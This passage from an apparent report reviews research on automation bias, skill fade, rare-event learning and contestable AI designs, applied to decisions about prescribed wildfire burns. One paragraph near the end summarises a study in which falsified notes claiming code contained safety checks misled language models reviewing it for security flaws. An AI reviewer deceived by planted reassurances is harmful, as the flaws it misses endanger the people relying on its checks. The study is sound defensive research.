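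### Time pressure, accountability and experience

These three factors ought to change how much people rely on automation, but the experiments disagree about each of them.

Rosbach and colleagues gave participants ten seconds for half of the images. The weight participants gave the AI's advice rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, but correct answers turned into wrong ones 19 times in each condition. The average error in those cases was 28 points under time pressure and 19 without it, which the researchers read as more severe automation bias. I'm doubtful, because with only 19 cases on each side and such widely scattered errors, a gap that large could arise by chance. Earlier studies also conflict on whether people in a hurry rely more or less on automation.

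Fire managers in a hurry tended to skip slow software, but with a fast AI the quickest option might be to accept its answer.

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied professional pilots using airline-style cockpit automation and found that telling them they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful people feel more accountable. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they had to account for their overall performance or accuracy.

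Neither experiment covers the fear of blame for overriding a recommendation that some wildfire managers described, which could easily increase automation bias.

The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. After an escape, a burn boss may sincerely recall a reassuring reading that nobody took, so investigators should give much more weight to readings written down at the time.

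Experience can reduce automation bias without removing it. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. The difference between the least and most experienced groups was about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, although only two participants had under five years' experience. The 2010 review found automation bias in both novices and experts. Lower reliance is not always better, because experts also make mistakes when they discount good advice.

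### Whether skills fade

To catch the software's mistakes, an overseer has to be able to do the task without it. Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, trace this problem to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 essay "Ironies of Automation". Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people the cases it can't handle, while taking away the practice that would have prepared people for them.

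The most direct evidence with AI comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that, before AI support arrived, doctors at four Polish centres detected precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, in examinations without AI, they detected them in 22.4 per cent, a relative fall of about a fifth. Bengio and colleagues report this as a 6 per cent fall in clinicians' ability to find tumours without AI about three months after its introduction, but the fall was six percentage points.

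The study compared two periods and was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. Still, it measured what doctors found in real patients, and much of the other evidence is weaker. For example, in a study of 666 people, heavy users of AI tools scored lower on a questionnaire about their own critical thinking, but people who dislike the effort of thinking critically may use AI more.

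Qadir and Mumtaz also cite an experiment in which students who practised with generative AI did better than other students during practice but 17 per cent worse in an exam without it. These students had never learned the skill, whereas the doctors seem to have lost some of the skill they had.

Fire agencies could face both problems. A veteran planner who lets an AI choose the fuel models may gradually stop noticing grass under the trees, and a trainee who starts with the AI may never learn to look for it. The trainee's problem is probably worse, because it lasts for a whole career and the agency has no earlier performance for comparison. A simple precaution is to have trainees choose the fuel models by hand on some real plans before they see the software's choice.

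### The problem of one in a thousand

Failures were far more common in most of these experiments than escapes are in the field.

| Setting | How often the rare event happened |
|---|---|
| AI estimates with substantial errors, pathology study | About 1 in 2 |
| Aid silent or wrong, Skitka's first experiment | 12 in 100 |
| Target present, Wolfe's rarest condition | 1 in 100 |
| Escaped burns, U.S. Forest Service, 2012 to 2021 | 1 in 1,160 |

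The comparison is rough because an escape is not the same as a failure of advice. Conventional fire models are often wrong by half without a fire escaping. The experiments are fairly realistic for errors of that kind, but much less informative about the rare error that leads to a disaster.

An experiment in which automation failed on average once in 1,160 events would be very hard to run. Skitka's students dealt with 100 events in about 67 minutes. At that pace, each participant would need almost 13 hours to work through 1,160 events, and if failures came at random, more than a third of participants would never see one. Showing that a remedy raised detection from 30 to 50 per cent would take about 93 failures in each of two groups, or roughly 2,400 hours of monitoring in total.

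The usual shortcut is to give each participant a run of successes and then one planned failure. This takes far fewer hours but yields only one useful result per participant, because anyone who notices the failure will be more suspicious afterwards. Volunteers also know they are in an experiment, and many will expect a trick, unlike a burn boss on a routine workday. For both reasons, laboratory studies probably underestimate how often people miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand cases.

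### From the simulator to a fire crew

Fire crews may do better than the people in these experiments because they can see the fire, work in teams, and could be hurt or lose their careers if it escapes.

Seeing the fire is the strongest of these, because flames and smoke are evidence independent of the software. But Skitka's students also had evidence in front of them that they knew was perfect, and they lacked a reason to look at it just then. A representative test fire gives a crew that reason, because everyone stops and watches before the burn continues. A test fire does not help with a plan written months earlier or a pile smouldering under snow.

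Teamwork offers less protection than it seems to. The student pairs are a poor model of a trained crew that has worked together for years, but Skitka mentions a companion study in which automation bias also remained a problem for two-person pilot crews. At Las Dispensas, several people in turn accepted the same wrong number. If the instrument works, a lookout who only takes readings is closer to the single-task condition, in which people monitored well.

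The consequences of an escaped burn are far more serious than anything in a laboratory, and might well make crews more careful. But they are so rare that most burn bosses never experience them, and the radiologists in the hospital study missed 30 per cent of the cancers even though real patients were at stake.

Agencies could measure this themselves. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff rely too much on AI. A fire agency could put a wrong crew calculation into a few of the plans it sends for technical review and count how many reviewers catch it. It would then correct any errors that remained before anyone approved the plans. Like the hospital study, this would test people during ordinary work, when they were not expecting a particular error. The drills would also make errors a little less rare, which should make reviewers more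 alert. An instructor could give a crew a false wind forecast in a simulator, but nobody should do so on a live burn.

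## Experiments on learning from rare and delayed outcomes

A burn boss who pays close attention can still learn the wrong lesson from a run of good results. Psychologists have studied this by offering the same gamble to two groups of people. One group reads the odds, while the other has to discover them by trial, and the two groups make very different choices.

### A sure loss or a rare large one

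In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 students in Israel to choose between risky and safe options. In one problem, students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, as it loses 3.2 points on average. Students played out their choices for real money, at two cents a point.

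Half the students read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two buttons, and each click on a button drew one outcome from its hidden odds. They could click as often as they liked before making the one choice that counted. Of the students who read the odds, 36 per cent gambled, compared with 72 per cent of those who learned by clicking.

Deciding whether to burn is similar, because calling off the burn brings a small, certain loss, while lighting it carries a small chance of a very large one.

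The table shows how many students chose the first option in this problem and three others.

| First option | Second option | Chose first, odds stated | Chose first, odds learned by clicking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

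Students who learned by clicking also avoided gambles with a rare large prize, so they seem to have given too little weight to rare outcomes, good or bad, rather than simply liking risk more. Someone reviewing advice who relies on experience may likewise decide that recalculating a crew number isn't worth doing, because it takes time and almost always confirms the plan.

People who read stated odds tend to make the opposite error and choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are, according to prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. The theory describes choices, not beliefs, so someone can know that a risk is 10 per cent and still act as if it were 20.

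Hertwig and colleagues suggest this is one reason doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure, while a doctor remembers hundreds of children who were fine. A burn boss and a homeowner downwind could disagree for the same reason, even if both accept the official escape rate.

### Small samples and recent results

Students clicked a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. The chance of never seeing an outcome that has a 10 per cent chance on each draw is 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent, over seven draws. In the problem with the 32-point loss, 12 of the 25 students saw the loss less often than its odds implied, and all 12 gambled. Six of the other 13 gambled.

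Recent draws also counted for more than early ones. When the researchers split each student's draws in half, the first half correctly predicted 59 per cent of final choices and the second half 75 per cent. Long experience therefore protects people less than it seems to against overlooking a rare loss. If a loss has a 10 per cent chance of occurring on each draw, someone who has drawn 30 times has only a 4 per cent chance of never having seen it. But if that person relies only on the last seven draws, there is a 48 per cent chance that none of them was a loss.

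Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that small samples cause the effect, because people reason sensibly from samples that happen to lack the rare event. Barron and Ursino (2013) set out to answer this objection in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. The results for the choice problem with the 32-point loss fit Fox and Hadar's view fairly well. Among students who saw the loss as often as its odds predicted, 46 per cent gambled, not far from the 36 per cent who gambled after reading the odds.

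But small samples can't explain the results of an earlier experiment by Barron and Erev (2003), in which people made the same choice 400 times and saw a result each time. They gambled on 60 per cent of trials, although at that rate they would have lost 32 points about 24 times. Recency is a more likely explanation.

The dispute matters to agencies because telling burn bosses the national escape rate could fix the problem if they only lack data, but not if recent results also outweigh what they know. In later experiments, Erev and his colleagues told people the odds and then let them choose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a one-in-20 chance of losing 20. People at first preferred the sure loss, but after fewer than five rounds of feedback they favoured the gamble. A burn boss who learned the escape rate in training might stop acting on it within a season.

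These losses were far more common than escapes, and the students were risking only cents. At a rate of one escape in 1,160 burns, almost all burn bosses have had none on their own burns, so the tendency to ignore the risk should be at least as strong among them as it was among the students. Training, colleagues and inquiry reports work against that tendency.

### Near misses that feel like successes

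People often take a near miss as reassurance, even though it reveals a danger without the damage and so ought to supply some of the experience they lack. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or survived by luck. Ratings of the lucky manager were similar to those of the successful one, and both differed significantly from ratings of the manager who failed.

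In further studies, people who knew about a near miss made riskier choices than people who didn't. The situation felt less dangerous to them, even if they didn't think failure had become less likely. A burn boss may therefore give an administrator a sensible estimate of the odds of an escape but no longer act on it.

The difference between the two readings can be large. Suppose a safe crew has fire cross its line on one burn in 50 and a risky crew on one in 10, and an administrator initially thinks the two kinds are equally likely. After 12 burns with one crossing, the chance that the crew is the safe kind is 34 per cent. If the administrator counts that burn as a success because the crew put the fire out, the chance appears to be 74 per cent.

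*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held in decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling, and among people with different levels of expertise.

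In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley found that people who heard about a harmless near miss were less likely to prepare for a hurricane than people who heard nothing about the past. Hearing about the near miss made them more optimistic in general, though it didn't change their willingness to take risks.

At Las Dispensas, the crew stopped a spot fire at a quarter of an acre about an hour and a half before the ranger declared a wildfire. Someone could accurately have reported either that the crew had caught the fire or that embers had crossed the line and landed in fuel dry enough to burn. The second report would probably have made people more cautious. However, nobody in these experiments was running a burn. A crew that described every spot fire as a narrow escape would also cancel many sound burns.

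A crew can't learn from near misses that nobody reports. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes Peter Madsen's study of two decades of anomalies on uncrewed NASA flights. People reported fewer near misses when the safety climate was poor, and more when the agency put safety ahead of other goals. A district that reports fewer spot fires in a year when it is behind on its burning may therefore have become less safe.

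### Reading flames and judging escape risk

Experience does make people very good at some parts of firefighting. In his early research, Gary Klein studied fireground commanders, who lead crews at fires in buildings. They could often recognise, for example, that a house was about to collapse. When deciding what to do, they usually thought of only one option, imagined how it would play out and changed it if they saw a flaw. Klein and two colleagues had expected them to compare two options.

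Early in his career, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure of his judgements, even after statistics from the training school showed that those judgements predicted almost nothing.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein tried to work out when to trust an expert's intuition. They agreed that the situation must contain regular cues to what will happen next, and that the person must have had enough practice with fast, clear feedback to learn those cues. They also agreed that confidence is a poor guide, because a mistaken intuition feels just like a skilled one.

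Reading flames meets both conditions fairly well. Flame length, smoke and wind are regular cues to what the fire will do in the next few minutes. When a burn boss changes the spacing of the ignition lines, the fire responds while they are still watching. Over ten seasons, a burn boss gets thousands of corrections this way.

Judging the chance of an escape only partly meets the first condition and barely meets the second. Dry fuel and shifting wind are real cues, but a burn that stays inside its lines looks the same afterwards whether the risk of escape was one in 10,000 or one in 20. Feedback on a pile burn can also take months. At Calf Canyon, a crew burning piles every week would have counted about a dozen more apparent successes before learning that the first piles were still burning.

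Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals being skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. Their example is weather forecasters, who predict temperature better than hail. A burn boss who is very good at reading flames will probably sound just as sure about the risk of the fire escaping, and colleagues can't easily tell which judgement rests on skill.

Kahneman and Klein describe firefighting as an environment with fairly reliable cues. Wilson, Winter and colleagues (2011) say in *Managing Wildfire Events* that fire management is not. I think both are right, because putting out a house fire is a different task from deciding whether to let a lightning fire burn for six weeks.

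When people can't learn a task from feedback, a statistical rule may do better. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine, in which mechanical predictions beat human judgement 63 times, tied 65 times and lost 8 times. They think lenders should use algorithms to predict loan defaults, partly because defaults are too rare for loan officers to learn from.

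This is a serious argument against relying on a burn boss's intuition about escapes, but burns differ from loans in ways that also limit an algorithm. Kahneman and Klein say an algorithm needs a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. Lenders have plenty of defaults to study, whereas the Forest Service had 43 escapes in ten years, and the climate is changing. Neither a veteran burn boss nor an AI trained on those fires has much basis for a precise estimate of escape risk.

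A team can still use what it knows about the site through Klein's premortem method, in which people imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and spend two minutes writing down why. At Las Dispensas, someone might have written "debris near the line" or "grass". The method is based on evidence that people think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain. That evidence does not show whether the method leads people to stop the right burns.

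### What fire managers chose

Wilson and colleagues tested Forest Service managers. They emailed all 645 people in certain agency posts with authority over wildfires and reached 613 of them. They analysed 206 complete responses, 172 from line officers and 34 from incident commanders and their senior staff. The group averaged 22 years in fire management. The researchers also telephoned some of those who had not responded and found them more cautious and more inclined to suppress fires, so the sample probably leans towards people who are comfortable letting fires burn.

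In one scenario, a wildfire threatened 100 homes. Some managers chose between saving 25 homes for certain and a 25 per cent chance of saving all 100. Others saw the same choice worded as losing 75 for certain or a 75 per cent chance of losing all 100. The odds of choosing the certain option were about 18 times higher when the wording was about homes saved. Including the manager's own home among those at risk made no clear difference.

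A second scenario offered nine options that traded the risk of a catastrophic fire within a year against the risk within ten years. Managers mostly reduced the short-term risk, and many explained that they could deal with the long-term risk in the meantime. The main exception was when their goal was a healthy ecosystem. The odds of minimising long-term rather than short-term risk were then about nine times higher than when the goal was public safety, though the plausible range is 2 to 32. Each extra year of experience raised those odds by about 5 per cent.

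In the third scenario, managers chose whether to suppress a wilderness fire that threatened no people or private property. The odds of choosing suppression were 35 times higher among those who said they normally suppressed such fires, but this estimate is very uncertain because only 19 people said so. Each year of experience raised the odds of suppression by about 12 per cent, which compounds to a roughly ninefold increase over 20 years.

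Experience was associated with more concern for the long term in the abstract, but with more suppression when managers faced an actual choice. Wilson and colleagues suggest that experienced managers know more about the consequences of a fire that goes wrong. One officer said that a single bad outcome "erases 10,000 atta-boys". Another thought that line officers who relied on decision trees should leave the role.

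Later experiments looked more closely at probability. Wibbenmeyer, Hand and colleagues (2013), in *Risk Preferences in Strategic Wildfire Decision Making*, asked federal wildfire managers to choose strategies for hypothetical fires. They compared the choices with those of someone who minimises expected loss, which for a single thing at risk is

expected loss = q × (1 − s) × z

Here q is the chance that the fire would reach the homes if nobody fought it, s is the chance that the strategy protects them, and z is their value. If homes worth $10 million have a 20 per cent chance of being reached, a strategy that works 90 per cent of the time leaves an expected loss of $200,000, and one that works 80 per cent of the time leaves $400,000. A manager who minimises losses should care twice as much about the difference between the two strategies if the homes are worth twice as much.

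Wibbenmeyer and colleagues concluded that fire managers may commit too many resources when damage is unlikely or would be small. How strongly the managers reacted to a change in probability depended on how close the probability was to zero or one, and on how much harm was possible.

Hand, Wibbenmeyer and colleagues (2015), in *Risk preferences, probability weighting, and strategy tradeoffs in wildfire management*, asked managers to choose between pairs of strategies. Each strategy had a good and a bad outcome, which differed in suppression cost, property damage and firefighters' exposure to fatal aviation accidents. The managers were risk-averse and again distorted the probabilities. When the researchers added information about the risk of firefighter deaths, managers tended to choose strategies with fewer expected aviation deaths but distorted the probabilities more, so adding a risk warning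 to a screen can improve one part of a decision and harm another.

Managers in the 2013 and 2015 experiments were told the probabilities, and people tend to give rare events too much weight when they read the odds. These results therefore may not contradict the idea that experienced people ignore rare disasters. A manager who is overcautious in a survey could still be overconfident on the 200th burn of a career. To find out, researchers would have to let fire managers learn the odds from a long series of simulated burns.

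### When people give up on a good algorithm

People can also abandon useful advice after seeing it fail. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called this algorithm aversion in 2015. In five experiments, people watched a statistical model, a person, both or neither make forecasts. They then chose whether to tie their pay to the model's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

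Later work showed that people don't dislike algorithms in general. In 2018 the same team found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight, which made them less accurate.

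The mistakes in the 2015 experiments were ordinary forecasting errors, not disasters. Burn bosses might therefore stop using a tool that often makes small errors but keep one that very rarely makes a disastrous error.

In three randomised experiments, Lu and Yin (2021) found that people who got no feedback on a machine-learning model's accuracy relied on it more when it agreed with them on cases they felt sure about. This effect changed once people learned how accurate the model was overall. A burn boss could easily judge software the same way, by whether it gives the expected answer on easy days. But software that gives those answers may share the burn boss's blind spots.

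### Trust before and after a first disaster

Before a first disaster, a manager's trust in a tool probably depends mostly on its recent results, its everyday accuracy and how often it agrees with the manager. A tool that fails badly once in a thousand burns can do very well on all three. Near misses may increase the manager's trust if the crew describes them as successes.

After a disaster, trust in the software is likely to fall sharply, and further than trust in a human adviser who made the same mistake. It may then recover even if nobody has fixed the software. A burn boss who runs 12 burns a year and judges the software by the last 20 will stop counting the disaster in under two years. These predictions come from laboratory experiments, none of which followed managers through a real disaster.

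One more escape would have raised the Forest Service's ten-year total from 43 to 44 and barely changed the estimated rate, but the cause of that escape can matter much more. If the software left out grass on one site, it may have done the same on fifty others, and the agency should stop using it for those sites until someone has checked their plans. If the prediction was wrong by an amount that was common in published tests, the agency has learned little new about the software and should ask why the plan had no margin for such an error. Officials could more easily apply this distinction if they had written it down before the fire.

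## Trials of recommendations designed to be challenged

Software can explain its advice in detail and still leave people no way to change it. Suppose a burn boss reads that 18 people are enough because the fire should spread at 22.8 chains an hour. This explains the advice, but to contest it, the burn boss also needs to see the fuel data behind it, submit evidence that the data are wrong and get a reply from someone who is obliged to give one. This must all happen early enough to affect the decision to light.

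People often respond to opaque algorithms by asking for explanations. Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019), in *Shaping Our Tools*, argued that professionals also need to be able to contest the systems they use, both when they make a decision and through governance that lets people continue to question the system. On a burn, someone might object in the morning that the fuel map is out of date. Under such governance, someone would review the objections at the end of the season and notice that ten concerned the same map.

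*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, 2022) summarises a framework Alfrink developed with three colleagues. Contestable AI is open and responsive to human intervention throughout its life, and allows a dialogue with the people its decisions affect. The framework has four features besides explanations: built-in safeguards, interactive controls, requests for intervention and tools for scrutiny.

For a burn, the people affected include the homeowners downwind. Before Las Dispensas, residents could raise concerns, but nobody had to act on them.

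Neither account shows that contestable systems lead to better decisions. Experimenters have mostly tested one feature at a time, and none of the experiments below involved a fire. A fair test has to count both the bad advice and the good advice that people reject.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them. Researchers call these obstacles cognitive forcing functions. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine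 and aviation, where checklists serve the same purpose.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its advice 64 per cent of the time if they saw it immediately and 48 per cent if they faced an obstacle. The obstacles raised the share who found the right ingredient on those questions from 8 to 27 per cent. People with no AI found it 49 per cent of the time, so the obstacles reversed less than half of the drop in accuracy.

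Overall accuracy was about the same with and without the obstacles, which implies that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. People also found the versions with obstacles more complex, and people who enjoy difficult thinking got most of the benefit.

These results combine data from all three obstacles, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the obstacles. The trial therefore doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

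More recent evidence suggests that people who have already formed an answer are reluctant to change it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. People who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time when the AI was right, and kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong.

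This stubbornness is useful if the first answer is sound. At Las Dispensas, a burn boss who had to write down a decision before reading the spot forecast would probably have written "go", and heeding the humidity warning would then have meant reversing a recorded decision.

Recording first answers also helps researchers measure reliance, but *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that they can't infer it when the first answer and the advice agree. If a burn boss's first answer matches the software's advice on 95 burns out of 100, only the other five provide any evidence about reliance.

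### Explanations that make checking cheaper

People are more likely to check advice when checking takes little effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this by asking people to solve mazes with four possible exits, helped by an AI that chose the right exit 80 per cent of the time. In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's route was drawn on the maze. The drawing made no clear difference in smaller mazes, which people could solve without much help. A written list of turns was no better than no explanation.

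In one version, the route changed colour after it passed through a wall. None of the 15 people who used it accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

Vasconcelos and colleagues did not report how often people rejected correct answers. But accuracy in the largest mazes rose, so any harm from those rejections was smaller than the benefit.

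Every wrong route in the mazes visibly crossed a wall, but errors in fire advice are often harder to see. A spread prediction based on an old fuel map, for example, can be wrong without containing any visible mistake. The crew calculation at Las Dispensas was more like the mazes, because a technical reviewer could have found the error in seconds if the plan had shown "sides of the fire counted: 1" beside the result.

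Explanations that don't make errors visible may only persuade people to agree with the AI. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that was right three-quarters of the time. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 70 to 75 per cent. People rejected wrong advice 40 per cent of the time without explanations and 38 per cent with them, a difference that could be chance. They became more accurate overall because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. The explanations described how the AI had reached its answer but contained no new evidence about the car.

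### Evidence in place of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposed evaluative AI, a design in which the software need not recommend anything. It can rule out unlikely options, and the person then asks for the evidence for and against any option they choose. A burn boss might compare lighting today, waiting a week and burning a smaller unit.

Two early trials reached different results. In *From Evidence to Decision*, Le and colleagues (2024) asked 302 people whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The model gave the wrong answer for half of the houses. When the model was wrong, people who saw its recommendation chose the same answer 74 per cent of the time. People who saw the evidence for all three prices, but no recommendation, did so 53 per cent of the time. When the model was right, the second group chose a different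 answer more often than the first, 24 per cent of the time compared with 18 per cent. Both groups took about 18 minutes.

The design failed when the evidence was misleading. For one expensive house, the evidence pointed to a medium price, and everyone who saw it chose medium. The same could happen with a fuel map that leaves out the grass, because the evidence for and against lighting a fire would come from the same map.

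Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from letting people request evidence for and against. In this trial, 375 people estimated the chance that strangers earned more than the median income. The group that could request evidence had the worst average score, although the differences between groups could be due to chance. They took about ten seconds longer per case than people who got only a recommendation. Only 63 per cent of them opened the evidence every time, even with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. Some burn bosses would likewise miss a warning that they had to click to see.

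Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, and measured how much evidence they wanted before saying yes. Accuracy was similar whether people got a recommendation, only evidence or no AI. But people with a recommendation said yes on weaker evidence, and knowing more about the task did not prevent this. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as people without AI. They took 49 seconds per decision, compared with 29 for people who got only a recommendation.

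"Bias" may be too strong a word for this, because people without AI were very reluctant to say yes and the recommendation moved them closer to neutral. More worryingly, people who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their standard for saying yes further between the ten practice rounds and the ten test rounds. If a burn boss's standard for lighting fell a little each season, the change would almost certainly not show up in that person's record of escapes.

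### Stating uncertainty or giving no advice

Displaying the software's confidence has not had very encouraging results. One version of the meal experiment displayed the AI's confidence when it was low, and people did no better than with an ordinary explanation. In the word experiment, the group that saw an explanation with uncertainty cues lowered its standard of evidence the most. The cues may have made the advice seem more careful and therefore more trustworthy.

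A burn boss would probably find a margin, such as "forecast minimum 9 to 13 per cent, limit 12", easier to use than a confidence percentage, such as "the software is 80 per cent confident". Unlike the percentage, the margin shows what could go wrong and gives the crew something to measure.

Another option is to give no advice when the software is likely to be wrong. Kornowicz cites a 2023 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which people saw recommendations only when the AI was more likely to be right. They thought more independently and followed bad advice less often.

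Withholding advice could direct a technical reviewer's attention to the plans most likely to be wrong. Suppose ten of 1,000 burn plans contain a serious error, and the software refuses to advise on 50 plans that include six of the ten. About one in eight of those 50 plans is wrong, so the reviewer has a good reason to recalculate each one by hand. But only about one in 240 of the other plans is wrong, compared with one in 100 overall, so the reviewer is more likely to miss the four remaining errors.

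The software also has to make its refusal to give advice obvious, because a reviewer could easily take a blank box to mean that there is no problem. A message such as "No advice: fuel data older than line clearing" also shows the reviewer what to check.

### Second models and assigned critics

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three experiments on second opinions. When people always saw a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation, they followed bad advice less often but also rejected good advice more often. This happened whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. When people could choose when to ask another person, they sometimes followed bad advice less often without rejecting good advice more often. A burn boss who calls a meteorologist about a doubtful forecast is making much the same choice.

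A second opinion that agrees with the first can make people less likely to reject wrong advice. Some people in the used-car trial saw two separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. When the two agreed, people rejected wrong advice 25 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent when they saw just the combined advice. They also accepted correct advice more often, 80 per cent of the time compared with 71 per cent.

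Agreement between the two assessments was not a sign of accuracy, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cases so that the AI was equally accurate whether the assessments agreed or not. Both assessments also came from the same model. Two fire models that share a wind forecast could similarly mislead a burn boss by agreeing. When the assessments disagreed, seeing the disagreement did not change people's decisions.

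Berger and colleagues tested a stricter form of independence, in which a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Across the ten datasets, this method was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The second person had to decide in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

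But when the AI was wrong, the method was 11.9 points less accurate than ordinary advice. People and the AI tended to make the same mistakes, and the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47 per cent of the time. The method did better overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. The method is a poor choice if the worst harm comes from the few cases in which the AI is wrong.

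An agency could be more cautious and cancel a burn whenever either the burn boss or the software rejects it, instead of having a second burn boss settle disagreements. Suppose the software and the two burn bosses would each independently reject 60 per cent of burns that would escape and 10 per cent of safe burns. Letting the second burn boss settle disagreements would stop 65 per cent of the escapes and 3 per cent of the safe burns. The cautious rule would stop 84 per cent of the escapes and 19 per cent of the safe burns. At the Forest Service's escape rate, the cautious rule is better only if an escape does more than about 980 times as much harm as a successful burn does good.

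Another approach is to assign a person or an AI to argue against the group. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an AI played devil's advocate in group discussions. One junior member felt less isolated: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another thought it would be better to save the energy if the outcome would be the same anyway. The first reaction is encouraging because some of the Las Dispensas crew had private doubts, but one person's account of how they felt isn't evidence of better decisions.

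*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested an assistant that adapted its explanations to the user's trust, arguing for its own answer in some cases and against it in others. Each group had 30 people. When users' trust was very high or very low, their accuracy rose from 58 to 68 per cent. A combined measure of following bad advice and rejecting good advice also improved, but it doesn't show how much each type of error changed.

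An AI critic may itself accept false reassurance too easily. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested how well language models found security flaws in computer code when using notes from another program, some of them deliberately falsified. False notes that the code contained a safety check reduced the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms did much less harm, because the models disputed them far more often.

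The risk form at Las Dispensas contained a false assurance of this kind, since it cited CONTAIN runs that nobody had made. An AI critic that read only the form might well have accepted it. In Liu and Gao's study, telling models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Checking each claim separately against the code raised one model's accuracy by 12 points and another's by about half as much, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. For a burn plan, the equivalent check would require the critic to open the CONTAIN output file.

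### When bad advice is rare

The advice in these trials was wrong between a fifth and half of the time. If advice is wrong only once in 1,000 cases, a design that makes people slightly more likely to reject good advice can do more harm than good. The earlier formula for vetoes gives the break-even point. A design that rejects more of both kinds is worthwhile if

harm from following bad advice / harm from rejecting good advice > 999 × (extra share of good advice rejected / extra share of bad advice rejected)

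For designs that make people reject less of both, the inequality runs the other way. The table compares each design with ordinary AI advice.

| Design | Bad advice rejected | Good advice rejected | Worthwhile if the harm ratio is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing functions (Buçinca and colleagues) | 16 points more | About 5 points more | Above about 310 |
| Evidence for every option (Le and colleagues) | 21 points more | 7 points more | Above about 320 |
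| Separate assessments (Mishra and colleagues) | 6 points less | 5 points less | Below about 800 |
| Independent answers and a tiebreaker (Berger and colleagues) | 12 points less | 10 points less | Below about 870 |

For a burn above a town, where one bad decision might do thousands of times as much harm as cancelling the burn, the first two designs look useful and the last two look dangerous. For a burn in a remote meadow, the ranking could easily be reversed. These thresholds are rough because they are based on the assumption that people would behave the same way if the advice almost never failed, when they would probably become less careful, as they did in the monitoring experiments.

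### A worked example from Las Dispensas

The following recommendation sheet is hypothetical, and no such sheet existed in 2022. The forecast, fuel history and crew figures come from the official review, but the triggers, reply deadline and filed objection are invented. The recommendation repeats the plan's mistake about crew size to show whether a reader could have found it.

| Part of the sheet | Entry before ignition on 6 April 2022 |
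|---|---|
| Recommendation | Light with at least 18 people; stop if humidity falls below 12% |
| Fuel-survey date | Fuel models chosen in 2019; not updated since contractors left debris near the lines in summer 2021 |
| Humidity margin | Forecast minimum 9–13%, limit 12%: between 3 points below the limit and 1 point above |
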